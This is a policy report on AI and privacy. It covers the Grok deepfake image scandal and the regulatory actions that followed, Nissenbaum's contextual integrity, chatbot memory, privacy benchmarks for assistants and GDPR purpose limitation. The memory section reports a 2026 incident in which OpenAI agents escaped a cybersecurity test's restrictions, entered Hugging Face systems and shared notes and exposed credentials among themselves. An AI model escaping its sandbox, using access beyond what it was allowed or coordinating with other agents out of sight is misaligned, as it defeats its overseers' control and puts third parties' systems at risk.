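Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, can generate and edit images. People can use it through its own app and website, through a feature in the social network X, or by tagging the @Grok account in a public thread on X. The app keeps an image private unless the user shares a link to it, but @Grok posts its reply publicly in the thread.

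The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), an investigation under Canada's private-sector privacy law, gives the dates of the product decisions that led to this arrangement. In March 2025 xAI let users generate images through @Grok, and about a month later it let them edit existing ones. In July it introduced a new image model, Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving a person's face in an edited photograph. On 23 and 24 December it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people. The button sent users to Grok's own website, but the complaints that followed were mainly about @Grok, where anyone could have a stranger's photograph altered and the result published automatically.

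xAI had assessed the privacy risks of Grok in general, but not those of @Grok. It told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that the account involved no new data processing and was merely "an alternative means of access" to existing services. The Commissioner accepted the point about data processing but found that @Grok needed its own assessment, because everyone with access to a thread could see the images. This is a clear example of a changed action. The same model had different consequences once its output went straight to the public.

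Use of the account surged after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. The Canadian timeline lists no new image model between July and the surge.

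Researchers made two main estimates of how many of Grok's images were sexualised. Conger and colleagues, at The New York Times, used two AI models to classify 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that 65%, or just over three million, sexualised men, women or children. It counted images of people in swimwear or underwear as well as in sexual positions, so the total is not a count of nude or illegal images. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because that estimate is based on only 101 images, chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low.

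X and xAI blamed "adversarial users" who had got around their safeguards, but AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* found that simple requests were enough. The companies also argued that users were primarily responsible for what they generated. This is partly fair, since someone requested every one of these images. The Commissioner replied that the companies had to ensure that the people depicted had consented, because they had developed the tool, hosted it and made it available as part of a business.

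The Canadian investigation concluded in June 2026 that both companies had broken the law, but the Commissioner did not consider the matter resolved. The companies agreed to outside audits and other measures but refused to suspend the image tool until they had proved that their safeguards worked. According to IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*, the Commissioner said he lacked the powers to enforce the law effectively.

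Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a case in January 2026 but decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). That left the platform X as the subject of the investigation. The case was still open in October, when Ofcom narrowed it to illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom had not issued provisional findings and planned another update before the end of the year. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

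The European Union's case is also about deployment. In January, the European Commission announced an inquiry into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the case was still pending in early December, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok.

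Other authorities are investigating data protection and possible crimes. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry in February. Britain's data privacy regulator was already investigating how the companies had handled personal data in developing and deploying Grok, according to Associated Press' *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation* (2026). Paris prosecutors had been investigating X since January 2025. They opened a judicial investigation, a step towards formal charges, on 6 May 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor’s Investigation Into Elon Musk’s X* (2026). Euronews (2026) reported that the allegations include complicity in spreading sexual abuse images of minors and sexually explicit deepfakes.

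### Would better training have prevented the harm?

These harms could be seen as failures of training that only came to light when somebody used the software. This argument is most convincing for the health algorithm. Its developer could have trained it to predict illness instead of cost, and a good measure of illness would probably have prevented much of the bias even if health systems had used the scores in the same way. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because records of unequal spending would only have made the software better at predicting unequal spending. But cost was the wrong target only because of how health systems used the score, so the developer needed to know about that use to choose a better target. The health systems could also have asked what the score predicted before they ranked patients by it.

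Better model training would also have helped Rite Aid's customers. EPIC cites a 2019 NIST study that tested most of the industry's facial recognition models and found the highest rates of false matches for Black women. A model trained on a wider range of faces might have made fewer such errors. The FTC did not name Rite Aid's suppliers, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between neighbourhoods came from the software and how much from the poor photographs the company put into the database. No amount of model training would have made Rite Aid count its errors or stopped an employee from searching a customer because of an alert.

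In Grok's case, the argument is strongest for images of children, because a model should refuse to make them whatever product a company builds around it. The Commissioner concluded that robust safeguards before launch could probably have prevented the harmful images while still letting users edit images. Grok typically refused to generate nudity but agreed to show people from photographs in revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Training it to refuse those requests too would have blocked many of the images of adults.

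Such a refusal would have had to cover everyone, including people who had agreed to the edit, because the model cannot check consent. X eventually chose such a broad rule for @Grok. On 8 January, eleven days after the companies say they learned of the problem, xAI limited image generation through the account to paying users and blocked requests for sexualised deepfakes. By 13–14 January, the share of @Grok's images that showed people in minimal clothing fell from about half to under 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). Grok's app and website could still produce far more explicit images than Grok on X.

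The companies achieved that decrease largely through filters and access limits, which they could have put in place before launch without retraining the model. X told the Commissioner that its measures had roughly halved Grok's violations involving unwanted sexual content, but the Commissioner noted that the original total was unclear. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on Grok's platform. Better refusals would have reduced the number of harmful images, but the companies decided separately whether @Grok would publish its images automatically.

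## What does contextual integrity say about reused data and models?

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains how an employer can violate job applicants' privacy by using the hospital's model on them, even when nobody has stolen or leaked a secret. The theory works well for the patients' recordings and for the diagnosis that an insurer infers from an applicant's voice, but it is much harder to apply to the step in between, when the hospital hands over the model.

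### Five parameters and a context

Nissenbaum set out the theory in a 2004 article, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, and developed it in her 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*. Diamantis (2025) recalls in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that American law at the time gave people little protection for information they had already shared. Nissenbaum argued that people still care where such information goes next. A patient who tells her doctor that she feels hopeless expects him to write it in her notes, and perhaps to consult a colleague, but not to tell her employer.

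To describe a flow of information, an analyst names five parameters.

- The subject is the person the information is about.
- The sender is whoever passes it on.
- The recipient is whoever gets it.
- The information type is the kind of fact involved, such as a symptom or a prescription.
- The transmission principle is the condition on which the information moves, such as consent or confidentiality.

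When a patient tells a doctor about a symptom in confidence, the patient is both subject and sender, and the doctor is the recipient. If the doctor then tells the patient's employer about the symptom, the subject and the information type stay the same, but the sender, the recipient and the transmission principle all change.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) argue in *Countering Privacy Nihilism* that a description is ambiguous if it omits any of the five parameters. They note that OpenAI and the facial recognition company Clearview AI have both defended their data collection by calling the data "publicly available". That phrase describes the data but not who collects it or on what terms, so it cannot show that the collection is appropriate.

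The norms for these flows come from contexts, which are areas of social life such as healthcare, education and commerce, each with its own roles, aims and values. Nissenbaum's test for a new practice has two steps. An analyst first compares the practice with the norms of its context, or with those of the most similar established context if the technology has created a new setting. A departure from the norms counts against the practice but does not rule it out. The analyst then considers general moral and political values, and whether the practice serves the ends of the context. For example, a clinic that runs a voice model on recorded visits departs from what patients expect. The practice could still pass if the model helps doctors treat depression earlier and patients keep speaking frankly, because the purpose of healthcare is to treat illness.

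Contextual integrity deliberately adopts a presumption in favour of existing norms. *Technology as uncharted territory* (Mussgnug, 2025) defends this presumption by arguing that such norms often reflect long experience, including lessons from past failures. Mussgnug would extend the presumption from privacy to professional standards. For example, a psychiatrist rules out other conditions before making a diagnosis and considers how the label might affect the patient. An employer who treats a depression score as a diagnosis skips both steps, and so breaks the norms of mental health care as well as those of privacy.

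### The voice model as three flows

The hospital example contains three flows, which the five parameters describe as follows.

| | Patient to researchers | Model to insurer | Applicant's voice to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient | No identifiable person | The applicant |
| Sender | The patient | The hospital | The applicant, who supplies only the recording |
| Recipient | The research group | The insurer | The insurer |
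| Information type | Recorded speech and medical records | A trained model | An estimate of depression |
| Transmission principle | Consent to medical research | A licence or public release | An application for cover, with no mention of a diagnosis |

When a patient gives her recordings to the researchers, the recipient changes from a doctor to a research group, and the transmission principle changes from medical confidence to consent. Both changes are familiar in healthcare. The researchers promise to limit what they do with the recordings, and their work may improve treatment, so the flow conforms to the norms of its context.

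When the applicant phones the insurer, the subject, sender and recipient are the ones he expects. The information type changes, because he answered questions about a policy and the insurer obtained an estimate of his mental health. The transmission principle changes too, because he knowingly gave the answers but not the estimate. These changes are enough to make the practice suspect. The insurer could reply that estimating risk is part of the purpose of insurance, and point to American insurers that set premiums partly by credit score. But some states restrict that practice, so the norms of insurance are themselves in dispute. An employer would have a weaker reply, because a depression score does not measure how well somebody will do a job.

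The transfer of the model has a sender and a recipient but no obvious subject. If the anonymisation has worked, the model contains no information about any particular patient. The hospital knows nothing about the applicants, who may not apply for years. The model captures a general relationship between speech and depression, but that is a fact about a population, like the finding that smoking causes cancer. Protecting patients better therefore makes it harder to describe the transfer as a flow of information about anyone.

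If the model has memorised a patient's records and can reproduce them, the difficulty disappears, because transferring the model is then a flow of information about the patient. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Disclosure* that memorised personal data needs a legal justification even before anyone extracts it. But good training-time safeguards are meant to prevent such memorisation.

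An analyst could still object to the transfer because of the terms on which patients gave their recordings. If patients gave them to improve treatment, the hospital arguably breaks the transmission principle by using them to equip an insurer. But the wronged party would then be the patients, who could waive the objection by signing a broader consent form, and the applicants would be harmed either way. An analyst could also ask whether the transfer damages healthcare itself, for instance by discouraging people from volunteering for research. That would require evidence about volunteers' behaviour, and the harm to applicants still would not count as a reason in its own right.

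### Inferred and low-level data

Nissenbaum examined inference more closely in a 2019 article, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*. She describes a chain in which low-level data feeds higher-level inferences, which can feed further inferences. A voice recording begins as a digital signal, which software might turn into measurements of speech, then a depression score, then a price. At each stage, an analyst has to ask whether the norms that permitted the lower-level data also permit the inference drawn from it. An applicant who lets an insurer record a call for quality control has not agreed to be diagnosed. Low-level data is harder to assess, because a mouse click or a raw sensor reading has no obvious meaning, and people may have no norms about it.

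Gajavalli and colleagues consider this a major limitation. They argue that the theory covers only data with a recognisable meaning, such as a person's age, and so cannot identify violations by the many AI services that depend on inference. Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that inference is a serious problem but think it is most serious for rules that depend on data type alone. A rule can also specify the recipient and the conditions. The US health privacy law HIPAA, for example, specifies who may receive different types of health information and what they may do with it. A regulator could similarly forbid insurers from estimating an applicant's health from a phone call, whatever vocal features their software uses.

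This reply works well when an insurer produces a depression score, because that score is clearly health information. It is less convincing if the insurer's software feeds the signal straight into a larger risk formula and never estimates depression separately. The result then has no obvious information type except "risk", which an insurer is entitled to assess. A regulator would have no medical label to look for, so it would need to restrict the input or the decision.

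*The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) summarises a survey by Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi, in which 598 people judged scenarios where AI-generated information went to advertisers, government agencies, technology firms or medical teams. Participants found it more appropriate to share inferences about a person's present or near future than predictions about the distant future. The researchers presented all the outputs as serving the public interest, so the survey does not show what people would think of an insurer using them for profit.

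Gajavalli and colleagues would instead define privacy by the harms it prevents. They asked 400 students about 14 possible harms from AI that infers traits to predict who will drop out of a course or to choose a job candidate. The students expected the use of demographic and personality data to lead to stereotyping, discrimination and manipulation, even though they were much less inclined to call such data private. This supports looking beyond the type of data. But the students expected inferences about creativity and motivation to produce biased decisions in education but not in hiring, so an approach based on harm still has to take account of context. Such an approach could recognise a harm to the applicant without first finding a norm that the insurer has broken.

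### Can AI infer everything from everything?

Engelmann and Nissenbaum argue that many impressive claims about AI inference rest on what they call conceptual overfitting, in which researchers take a complicated idea, such as depression or political orientation, and fit it to whatever data is easy to obtain. They are responding to "privacy nihilism", their term for the wish to abandon data categories on the grounds that AI can infer any fact about a person from any data. If AI could do that, special rules for health records would have little point, because an insurer could learn the same things from shopping lists.

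One of their examples is a 2017 study of depression and social media photographs. The researchers paid online workers to complete a depression questionnaire, used the answers to label each person depressed or healthy, and trained a model to predict the label from the colours in their pictures. Clinicians also use interviews, medical history and physical examinations to diagnose depression. Engelmann and Nissenbaum question whether a model that links colours to questionnaire answers can identify the same condition that clinicians diagnose.

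They contrast this with AlphaFold, the protein-structure model whose developers won a Nobel Prize in 2024. AlphaFold learned from structures that more than 50,000 biologists had contributed to a shared database since 1971, so its training data was based on decades of theory and careful measurement. A user can learn much less from a high accuracy score when the labels are poor. Errors can also accumulate when one inference feeds another, as in software that uses a phone's motion sensor to infer how somebody is moving and then infers an emotion from the movement.

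Kintsugi's model also learned from questionnaire answers, so part of this criticism applies to it. Its input is more relevant than the colours in a photograph, since clinicians listen to how patients speak. But an insurer can make money from any score that predicts claims slightly better than chance, even if the model does not capture what depression is and many individual scores are wrong. Engelmann and Nissenbaum give a good reason to keep special rules for health data, but their criticism of weak inferences does not protect an applicant from an insurer that finds those inferences profitable. The criticism may also apply less to ordinary text, from which language models have inferred facts such as where a writer lives.

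### Norms that companies can change

Because contextual integrity is based on norms, it may end up approving whatever has become normal. Gajavalli and colleagues give the example of posting photographs online. Once most people do this, the theory may not identify it as a privacy problem, even though image generators have made it more dangerous. An analyst could answer that making a sexual deepfake is a new flow, with its own recipients and conditions. That answer works when the change is sudden, as it was when @Grok began publishing edited photographs.

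Gradual change is a greater problem. An insurer might start by analysing callers' voices for fraud, then for annoyance, then for stress and finally for depression. If callers get used to each stage before the next begins, each one may seem to fit existing norms. Diamantis argues that companies could use gradual change as a legal strategy if courts adopted the theory. If a judge wrongly forbids a practice, the company can change it slightly and try again, but if the judge wrongly allows it, people have time to accept it as normal.

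Diamantis also doubts that judges would agree on which context applies. Supporters of the theory have compared Google's search engine to a public library, where readers expect their borrowing records to stay private. Google would probably describe its users as customers, or as an audience for advertisers. Even if judges accepted the library comparison, Google could argue that it may demand identification before anyone runs a search, because Diamantis had to show his driving licence when he took his son to get a library card. Companies can pay lawyers to develop such arguments, and a ruling about one context gives little guidance about another.

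Nissenbaum's second step partly answers the problem of changing norms, because a practice can be normal and still fail to serve the ends of its context. People can also get used to a practice without approving of it. In Shore Ingber and Andalibi's survey, people who felt more resigned about digital privacy judged the sharing of AI outputs less appropriate. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider describe interviews with 19 American high school students, about half of whom were uneasy about monitoring software. Schools often make such software compulsory, so students' use of it is weak evidence that they accept it.

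Diamantis is predicting how judges would behave, and he does not claim that any rival theory would do better. His prediction applies mainly to judges who must weigh open-ended values in each case. Legislators could instead use contextual integrity to write a specific rule, such as a ban on diagnosing job applicants from their voices, which judges would then only have to apply. Diamantis himself suggests prohibiting some practices no matter how accustomed people become to them. He also suggests ranking the values that matter and defining the context from one party's point of view, though he wonders whether the result would still be contextual integrity.

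### Context and purpose

The law's principle of purpose limitation resembles contextual integrity, but it applies to a purpose that the company chooses and states, whereas a context and its norms come from wider social practice. For example, an insurer could specify from the start that it will analyse calls for signs of illness, although the GDPR's other rules, including those on health data, might still prevent the analysis. Under contextual integrity, the analysis would be inappropriate, even if announced, if it violated what people reasonably expect when they apply for insurance.

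Contextual integrity can also be more permissive than the GDPR. Suppose a hospital records phone calls to train its receptionists and later uses the recordings to find patients who need urgent psychiatric care. The new use has a good defence under contextual integrity because it serves the ends of healthcare. But the GDPR treats it as a new purpose, so the hospital would have to show that the use passes the compatibility test or has another legal basis.

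At the symposium that Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider describe, the computer scientist Noah Apthorpe compared contextual integrity with data minimisation, a GDPR principle that depends on purpose. He found that companies can exploit contextual integrity by using misleading design to shape what people expect, which he calls "context gaming", and can exploit data minimisation by stating a purpose so broad that almost any data seems necessary. He recommended using both standards, since each can expose abuses that the other misses.

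Even used together, the two give no clear reason to stop the hospital from transferring its model if the model contains no personal data.

### Adding purpose and a minimum standard

*CA-CI* (Roemmich, Martin and Schaub, 2026) proposes making purpose a sixth parameter. Nissenbaum's theory usually treats purpose as an optional part of the transmission principle, which worked well enough when an analyst could guess it from the context. General-purpose AI makes it harder to guess. For example, a company might introduce an AI assistant to summarise meetings and draft emails, then use the same stored data to estimate employees' productivity. The subjects, senders and recipients could stay the same, so an analyst who checked only the original five parameters might miss the change.

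In a conference talk, Roemmich and colleagues applied contextual integrity to Foodinho, a food delivery company. The company collects customers' ratings of deliveries to evaluate its service. If it then uses them to evaluate its riders, the ratings and the people who submit them are the same, but the purpose changes and the context shifts from a market for meals to a market for labour. Roemmich and colleagues consider the norms for this second use ambiguous and recommend notice and consent, along with ways for riders to see and contest the results.

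They also add a minimum standard of dignity that applies in every context. They take it from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who lists ten capabilities that a dignified life requires, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment. A practice that pushes any of these below a minimum level is unacceptable, whatever the local norms. If a practice weakens a capability but the organisation can repair the damage, the risk is high and the organisation must reduce it. This responds to the worry about changing norms, since the minimum does not fall as people get used to surveillance.

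The proposal makes it easier to object to the employer's use of the voice model because the purpose has changed from treating people to selecting them. Nussbaum's capability of control over one's environment also includes the chance to seek work on an equal basis. The proposal helps less when the hospital publishes the model, because a published model may have no single purpose. Roemmich and colleagues widen the idea of an information flow to include a model's internal states, but this does not determine which future applicant should count as the subject. Assessors would also have to decide when a capability has fallen too low, and the paper's examples do not show whether they would agree.

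### Memory pooled across sessions

Chatbots with memory can move information between contexts during everyday use. KC and colleagues distinguish this from memorisation in training. A memory feature stores what a user has said and retrieves it in later conversations, so the user can usually inspect or delete the entries. A user might mention an illness while asking for health advice, and the chatbot might later draw on it in an email to a colleague. The user may have turned the memory on, but probably expected the chatbot to use that information only in conversations about health.

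KC and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how harm can arise even when each step appears lawful. A cancer survivor has a legal right in their country not to tell insurers about the past diagnosis. The survivor confides in a chatbot that they fear the cancer will return, and later asks it to help with an insurance questionnaire. The chatbot drafts answers that don't mention cancer but do mention regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. The insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk based on those answers.

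The chatbot company could say it used the stored conversation for its stated purpose, personalised assistance, and the insurer could say it assessed only what the applicant submitted. KC and colleagues call the result "compositional" harm, meaning that each step seems legal by itself, but the harm occurs only when all the steps are combined, and together they break the norms under which the person first shared the information. They acknowledge that a regulator might find a violation in the chatbot's draft or the insurer's assessment. The applicant could also have noticed the hints and removed them. Even so, a review of the chatbot's security or the accuracy of the insurer's software could easily miss the problem.

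AI agents can also create shared memory that nobody planned. KC and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped the restrictions on a cybersecurity test and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some agents left notes in an external storage service, where agents working on other tasks found them. The agents also passed exposed login details to one another this way.

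One remedy is to store each memory's context with its content and check that context before using the memory elsewhere. Companies can also keep data from some uses separate. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) cites ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare, which separate health conversations from other data. This would limit what reaches an unrelated conversation, but it would not stop an insurer from inferring an illness from an applicant's own words.

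### Tests of assistants

Researchers have begun to test whether assistants respect such boundaries. In a typical test, they give a model a task and some personal details, having decided beforehand which details it should use. To book a medical appointment, for example, an assistant may need to share a patient's symptoms but not her salary. *It Takes Two* (2026) expresses the ideal as an equation:

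P(response | A, D, T) = P(response | A, T)

Here T is the task, A is the information the assistant may disclose and D is the information it may not. The probability of any response should be the same whether or not the assistant has access to D. The assistant must also complete the task, since otherwise it could pass by saying nothing.

CI-RL, an earlier training method, scores a response as the share of allowed details it includes minus the share of forbidden ones. A response that includes four of five allowed details and one of four forbidden ones scores 0.8 minus 0.25, or 0.55. This single score can hide a serious leak in a useful answer. *It Takes Two* therefore reports three results on the CI-RL test tasks: how well the model keeps the necessary details, how well it withholds the others, and how often it does both. The researchers average the results over five responses to each prompt.

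They also use PrivacyLens, which tests agents that act through tools such as email. Another model, GPT-5-mini, rates the helpfulness of the agent's final action from 0 to 3. The test measures how often that action reveals sensitive information, first for all actions and then for helpful ones only. The second measurement prevents an agent from appearing safe just because it is unhelpful.

*It Takes Two* finds that even leading models remain unreliable at deciding what to disclose, and that existing remedies often make them worse at their tasks. In the paper's method, a model explains why each detail is or is not appropriate to share, and is then trained on those explanations. This consistently improved the combination of privacy and usefulness in seven models with roughly four to eight billion parameters, including in tests with agents and accumulated memories. The main commercial assistants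 use larger models, which might benefit less.

These tests measure a narrower skill than Nissenbaum's theory describes. In *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (2025), Yan Shvartzshnaider and Vasisht Duddu criticise researchers for adopting the theory's vocabulary without its core principles. Ganesh and colleagues, who build on this criticism, explain that many tools take a fixed set of norms from laws, surveys or the developers' own judgement and remove whatever those norms forbid. A law may not match what people consider appropriate, and a survey of individual preferences may miss interests people share as a group. Norms also change, so a fixed set can become outdated.

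Ganesh and colleagues found a similar neglect of context in research on protecting the prompts that people send to chatbots. Of the 228 papers they examined, 31 were on this subject. More than three-quarters of those papers proposed general-purpose methods, and more than half did not discuss their limitations. All 11 publicly available privacy tools they reviewed were for general chatbot use. They recommend testing tools in particular settings, because an athlete planning a marathon and an employee handling confidential documents need different protection.

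*It Takes Two* illustrates the criticism about core principles. It defines the allowed information as the minimum needed to complete the task, which is closer to data minimisation than to contextual integrity. A test based on this definition could also miss the harm to the cancer survivor. The chatbot's draft never mentions cancer, so it would pass a test that checked only for the diagnosis, even though its hints are enough to raise the premium.

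The definition also doesn't cover whether the task itself is appropriate. If an insurer asks its assistant to rank applicants by signs of depression, the assistant needs those signs to do the job, so a test could count their use as appropriate.

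## What does purpose limitation require when data trains AI?

Tests of AI assistants start from a given task, but European data protection law also restricts which tasks an organisation may use personal data for. The purpose limitation rule in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires an organisation's purposes to be "specified, explicit and legitimate". A hospital can use its patients' recordings for a new purpose only if that purpose is compatible with the one it gave the patients.

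### The compatibility test

Article 6(4) lists five factors for judging whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one: the link between the two purposes, the context in which the organisation collected the data, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for data subjects, and the safeguards. Other factors can count too. The organisation that wants to reuse the data makes this assessment itself. It can skip the assessment if the data subjects consent to the new purpose or a suitable law permits it.

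Suppose the hospital told its volunteers that it would study how speech changes during treatment for depression. It still holds the recordings in identifiable form and is considering using them to train either a screening tool for its own clinics or a tool to help an insurer set premiums.

The link is close for the screening tool, since finding depressed patients is part of treating them. It is weak for the insurer's tool. Both tools would learn the same relationship between voice and illness, but two purposes are not linked just because the same software could serve them.

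Context mostly means the relationship between the patients and the hospital, and what it led the patients to expect. The patients spoke to people who owed them a duty of confidence, and some may have depended on those people for treatment. They would probably not be surprised that the hospital's doctors use a tool based on the study, but few would expect the hospital to work for an insurer.

The nature of the data counts against both proposals, because the GDPR gives health data special protection. Even if the hospital passes the compatibility test, it can use the data only under an Article 9 exception, such as explicit consent or certain kinds of research.

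The possible consequences are mild for a patient whose recording helps train a screening tool. The insurer's tool is riskier for her, since she may one day apply for a policy. But the factor covers only consequences for data subjects, here the patients. If the insurer used the tool to refuse cover to 10,000 other people, their losses would not count under this factor.

The last factor is safeguards, including encryption and pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes so that only someone with extra information can tell whose record it is. The hospital could offer these for either proposal. Better protection for the patients therefore makes it easier to justify training the insurer's tool, even though the applicants gain nothing from it.

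The screening tool would probably pass the compatibility test, and the insurer's tool would probably fail it. For the insurer's tool, the hospital would then need new consent from the patients or a law that permits the use. Even for a compatible purpose, it would normally have to tell the patients before it began. These rules give patients useful protection, but the hospital can avoid needing consent or a law by training only the screening tool and later licensing the finished model to the insurer. If the model contains no personal data, licensing it involves no further processing of the patients' data, so the compatibility test would not apply.

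### Research and statistics

Article 5(1)(b) treats scientific research and statistics as compatible with the data's original purpose, whatever it was, as long as the organisation follows safeguards. For example, it must use no more data than it needs and avoid identifying people where it can. A clinic that recorded consultations to write up its notes could therefore reuse the recordings to study speech and depression without having to show a link between the two purposes.

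Training a model resembles producing statistics, since software turns many people's records into numbers that describe general patterns. Under Recital 162, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, statistical work produces aggregate data, not personal data, and nobody uses the result to support "measures or decisions regarding any particular natural person". A voice model could meet the first condition but would fail the second if an insurer used it to assess an applicant.

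Read literally, the recital would protect people outside the dataset, because it refers to any person. But it would also rule out much of ordinary medicine. When a doctor urges Dwork's smoker, Mary, to quit, he uses statistics about other people to support a decision about her, and hardly anyone would say the study had therefore lost its statistical purpose.

A narrower reading would only stop an organisation from using statistical work to make decisions about the people studied. In 2013, European data protection authorities similarly advised keeping research data separate from decisions about the individuals concerned. The narrower reading would protect the patients but not the applicants. An intermediate reading would let a doctor weigh a published finding but stop an insurer from using a model that turns an individual applicant's voice into a score. This reading seems to fit the recital's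 wording most closely without outlawing epidemiology, though the GDPR does not make this distinction itself.

The recital would be hard to enforce in any case, because recitals help courts interpret a law's articles but do not create duties, and Article 5(1)(b) does not mention decisions about individuals. Timing also makes enforcement difficult. A hospital that trains a model for an insurer's pricing team can't plausibly call its purpose statistical, but if it trained the model for a study and sold it three years later, it could say that its purpose was statistical at the time. The insurer never relied on the allowance, so a regulator would have to prove that the hospital misdescribed its plans from the start.

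The hospital could also call the training scientific research. Under Recital 159, research should be interpreted broadly to include technological development and privately funded work, and the recital contains no assumption about later decisions. EU governments are now negotiating a formal definition in the Council of the EU as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. An April 2026 Council note proposed that research should be autonomous, contribute to the public interest and produce results that others can verify.

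Thirteen business and consumer groups objected to this approach in an open letter, *Getting the Digital Omnibus right* (2026). They complained that the draft under discussion in September had removed commercial interests and technological development from the definition and mentioned them only in recitals. A company has a lot to gain from a wide definition, because under the plan described in a June note from the Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), reuse for scientific research would count as compatible "without additional requirement". A strict definition might keep an insurer's product team from claiming this allowance, but it would not affect a university hospital that did genuine research and then released its model.

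### Opinion 28/2024 on anonymous models

The hospital's original purpose can restrict what happens to the model only while the model contains personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, explained how to judge whether a model contains personal data. The Board adopted the opinion in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request.

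The Board rejected the idea that a model is always anonymous because it consists of numbers. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training set is insignificant, and so is the likelihood that a user could obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident. The assessment must cover every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

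A developer can support its case with evidence about how it selected the data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted attacks such as membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training set. The developer must document all this, because the GDPR requires organisations to be able to show that they comply. Some models cannot pass, such as one built to imitate a particular person's voice from recordings of it.

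Many language models would be difficult to make anonymous because they memorise training data. A depression detector that returns only two scores has fewer ways to reveal a patient's record, provided the developer does not publish the whole model. An insurer would want this kind of model, which may therefore be one of the easier kinds to make anonymous.

The Board then used three scenarios to consider what follows if the developer trained a model unlawfully, for example by using recordings for an incompatible purpose.

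| Scenario | Effect of the unlawful training on later use |
|---|---|
| The model still contains personal data, and the same organisation deploys it | Authorities decide case by case, partly by asking whether training and deployment have separate purposes |
| The model still contains personal data, and another organisation deploys it | The deployer should make an appropriate check that the developer did not train the model unlawfully |
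| The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it | The unlawful training does not affect the lawfulness of later use |

The deployer's check in the second scenario might cover where the data came from and whether an authority or court has already found a breach. The check should be more thorough when the risks are greater for the people whose data is in the model. An insurer that obtained a model from an unknown source, and whose model leaks training data, would have more to investigate than a clinic that bought a well-documented one.

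In the third scenario, the GDPR no longer applies to running the model. Suppose the hospital never told its patients about the training but used differential privacy and can show that nobody is likely to recover their data. An authority could still act against the hospital for how it used the patients' data, and the Board lists erasing a model among possible corrective measures. But the hospital's breach would not make it unlawful under the GDPR for the insurer to use the anonymous model it obtained.

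This could encourage developers to break the rules first and anonymise later, especially if they expect a modest penalty and a valuable model. The Board's position still follows from what the GDPR protects. If no information about a patient remains in the model, using it on somebody else does not process her data again. An argument for barring the insurer from using the model would then need a basis other than the patient's data, such as the harm to applicants.

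The GDPR still protects applicants when the insurer analyses their calls. The insurer needs its own legal basis for each analysis, plus an exception for health data if it estimates depression. Purpose limitation also applies to the applicant's recording. If the insurer recorded the call to process an application or check the quality of its service, using the recording to look for illness is a new purpose. The applicant is now the data subject, so the compatibility test covers the harm of a refusal or a higher price, which it did not cover when the hospital applied it.

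Purpose limitation is therefore much more valuable to affected people when it applies to the deployer than when it applies to the developer. But an insurer avoids the compatibility test if it announces health screening before it records anyone, and the applicant must then rely on the GDPR's other rules. Opinion 28/2024 does not cover the compatibility test or the rules on health data, so it does not settle how they would apply to such a call.

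### How specific must a training purpose be?

A developer can say what a depression detector is for, but may be unable to name most of the eventual uses of a general-purpose model. People learn almost nothing about what will happen to their data from a stated purpose such as "training AI".

According to guidance on developing AI systems from the CNIL, France's data protection authority, if a developer already knows how an organisation will use the system, that use determines the purpose of the training. If the developer does not know, it can instead state the type of model and the functions and capabilities the model could feasibly have. For example, a developer might say it is building a large language model to answer questions, write and correct text, translate and summarise. The CNIL also encourages developers to identify the riskiest capabilities they can foresee, the functions they have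 excluded and the conditions under which others may use the model.

Britain's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, has taken a similar approach under the UK GDPR. In its 2024 work on generative AI, it warned that a developer who defines its purpose as broadly as building a generative AI model would struggle to explain which processing that purpose covers. It also treats developing a model and developing an application based on it as separate purposes, so a company that fine-tunes a chatbot for recruitment can't rely on the purpose stated by whoever trained the original model.

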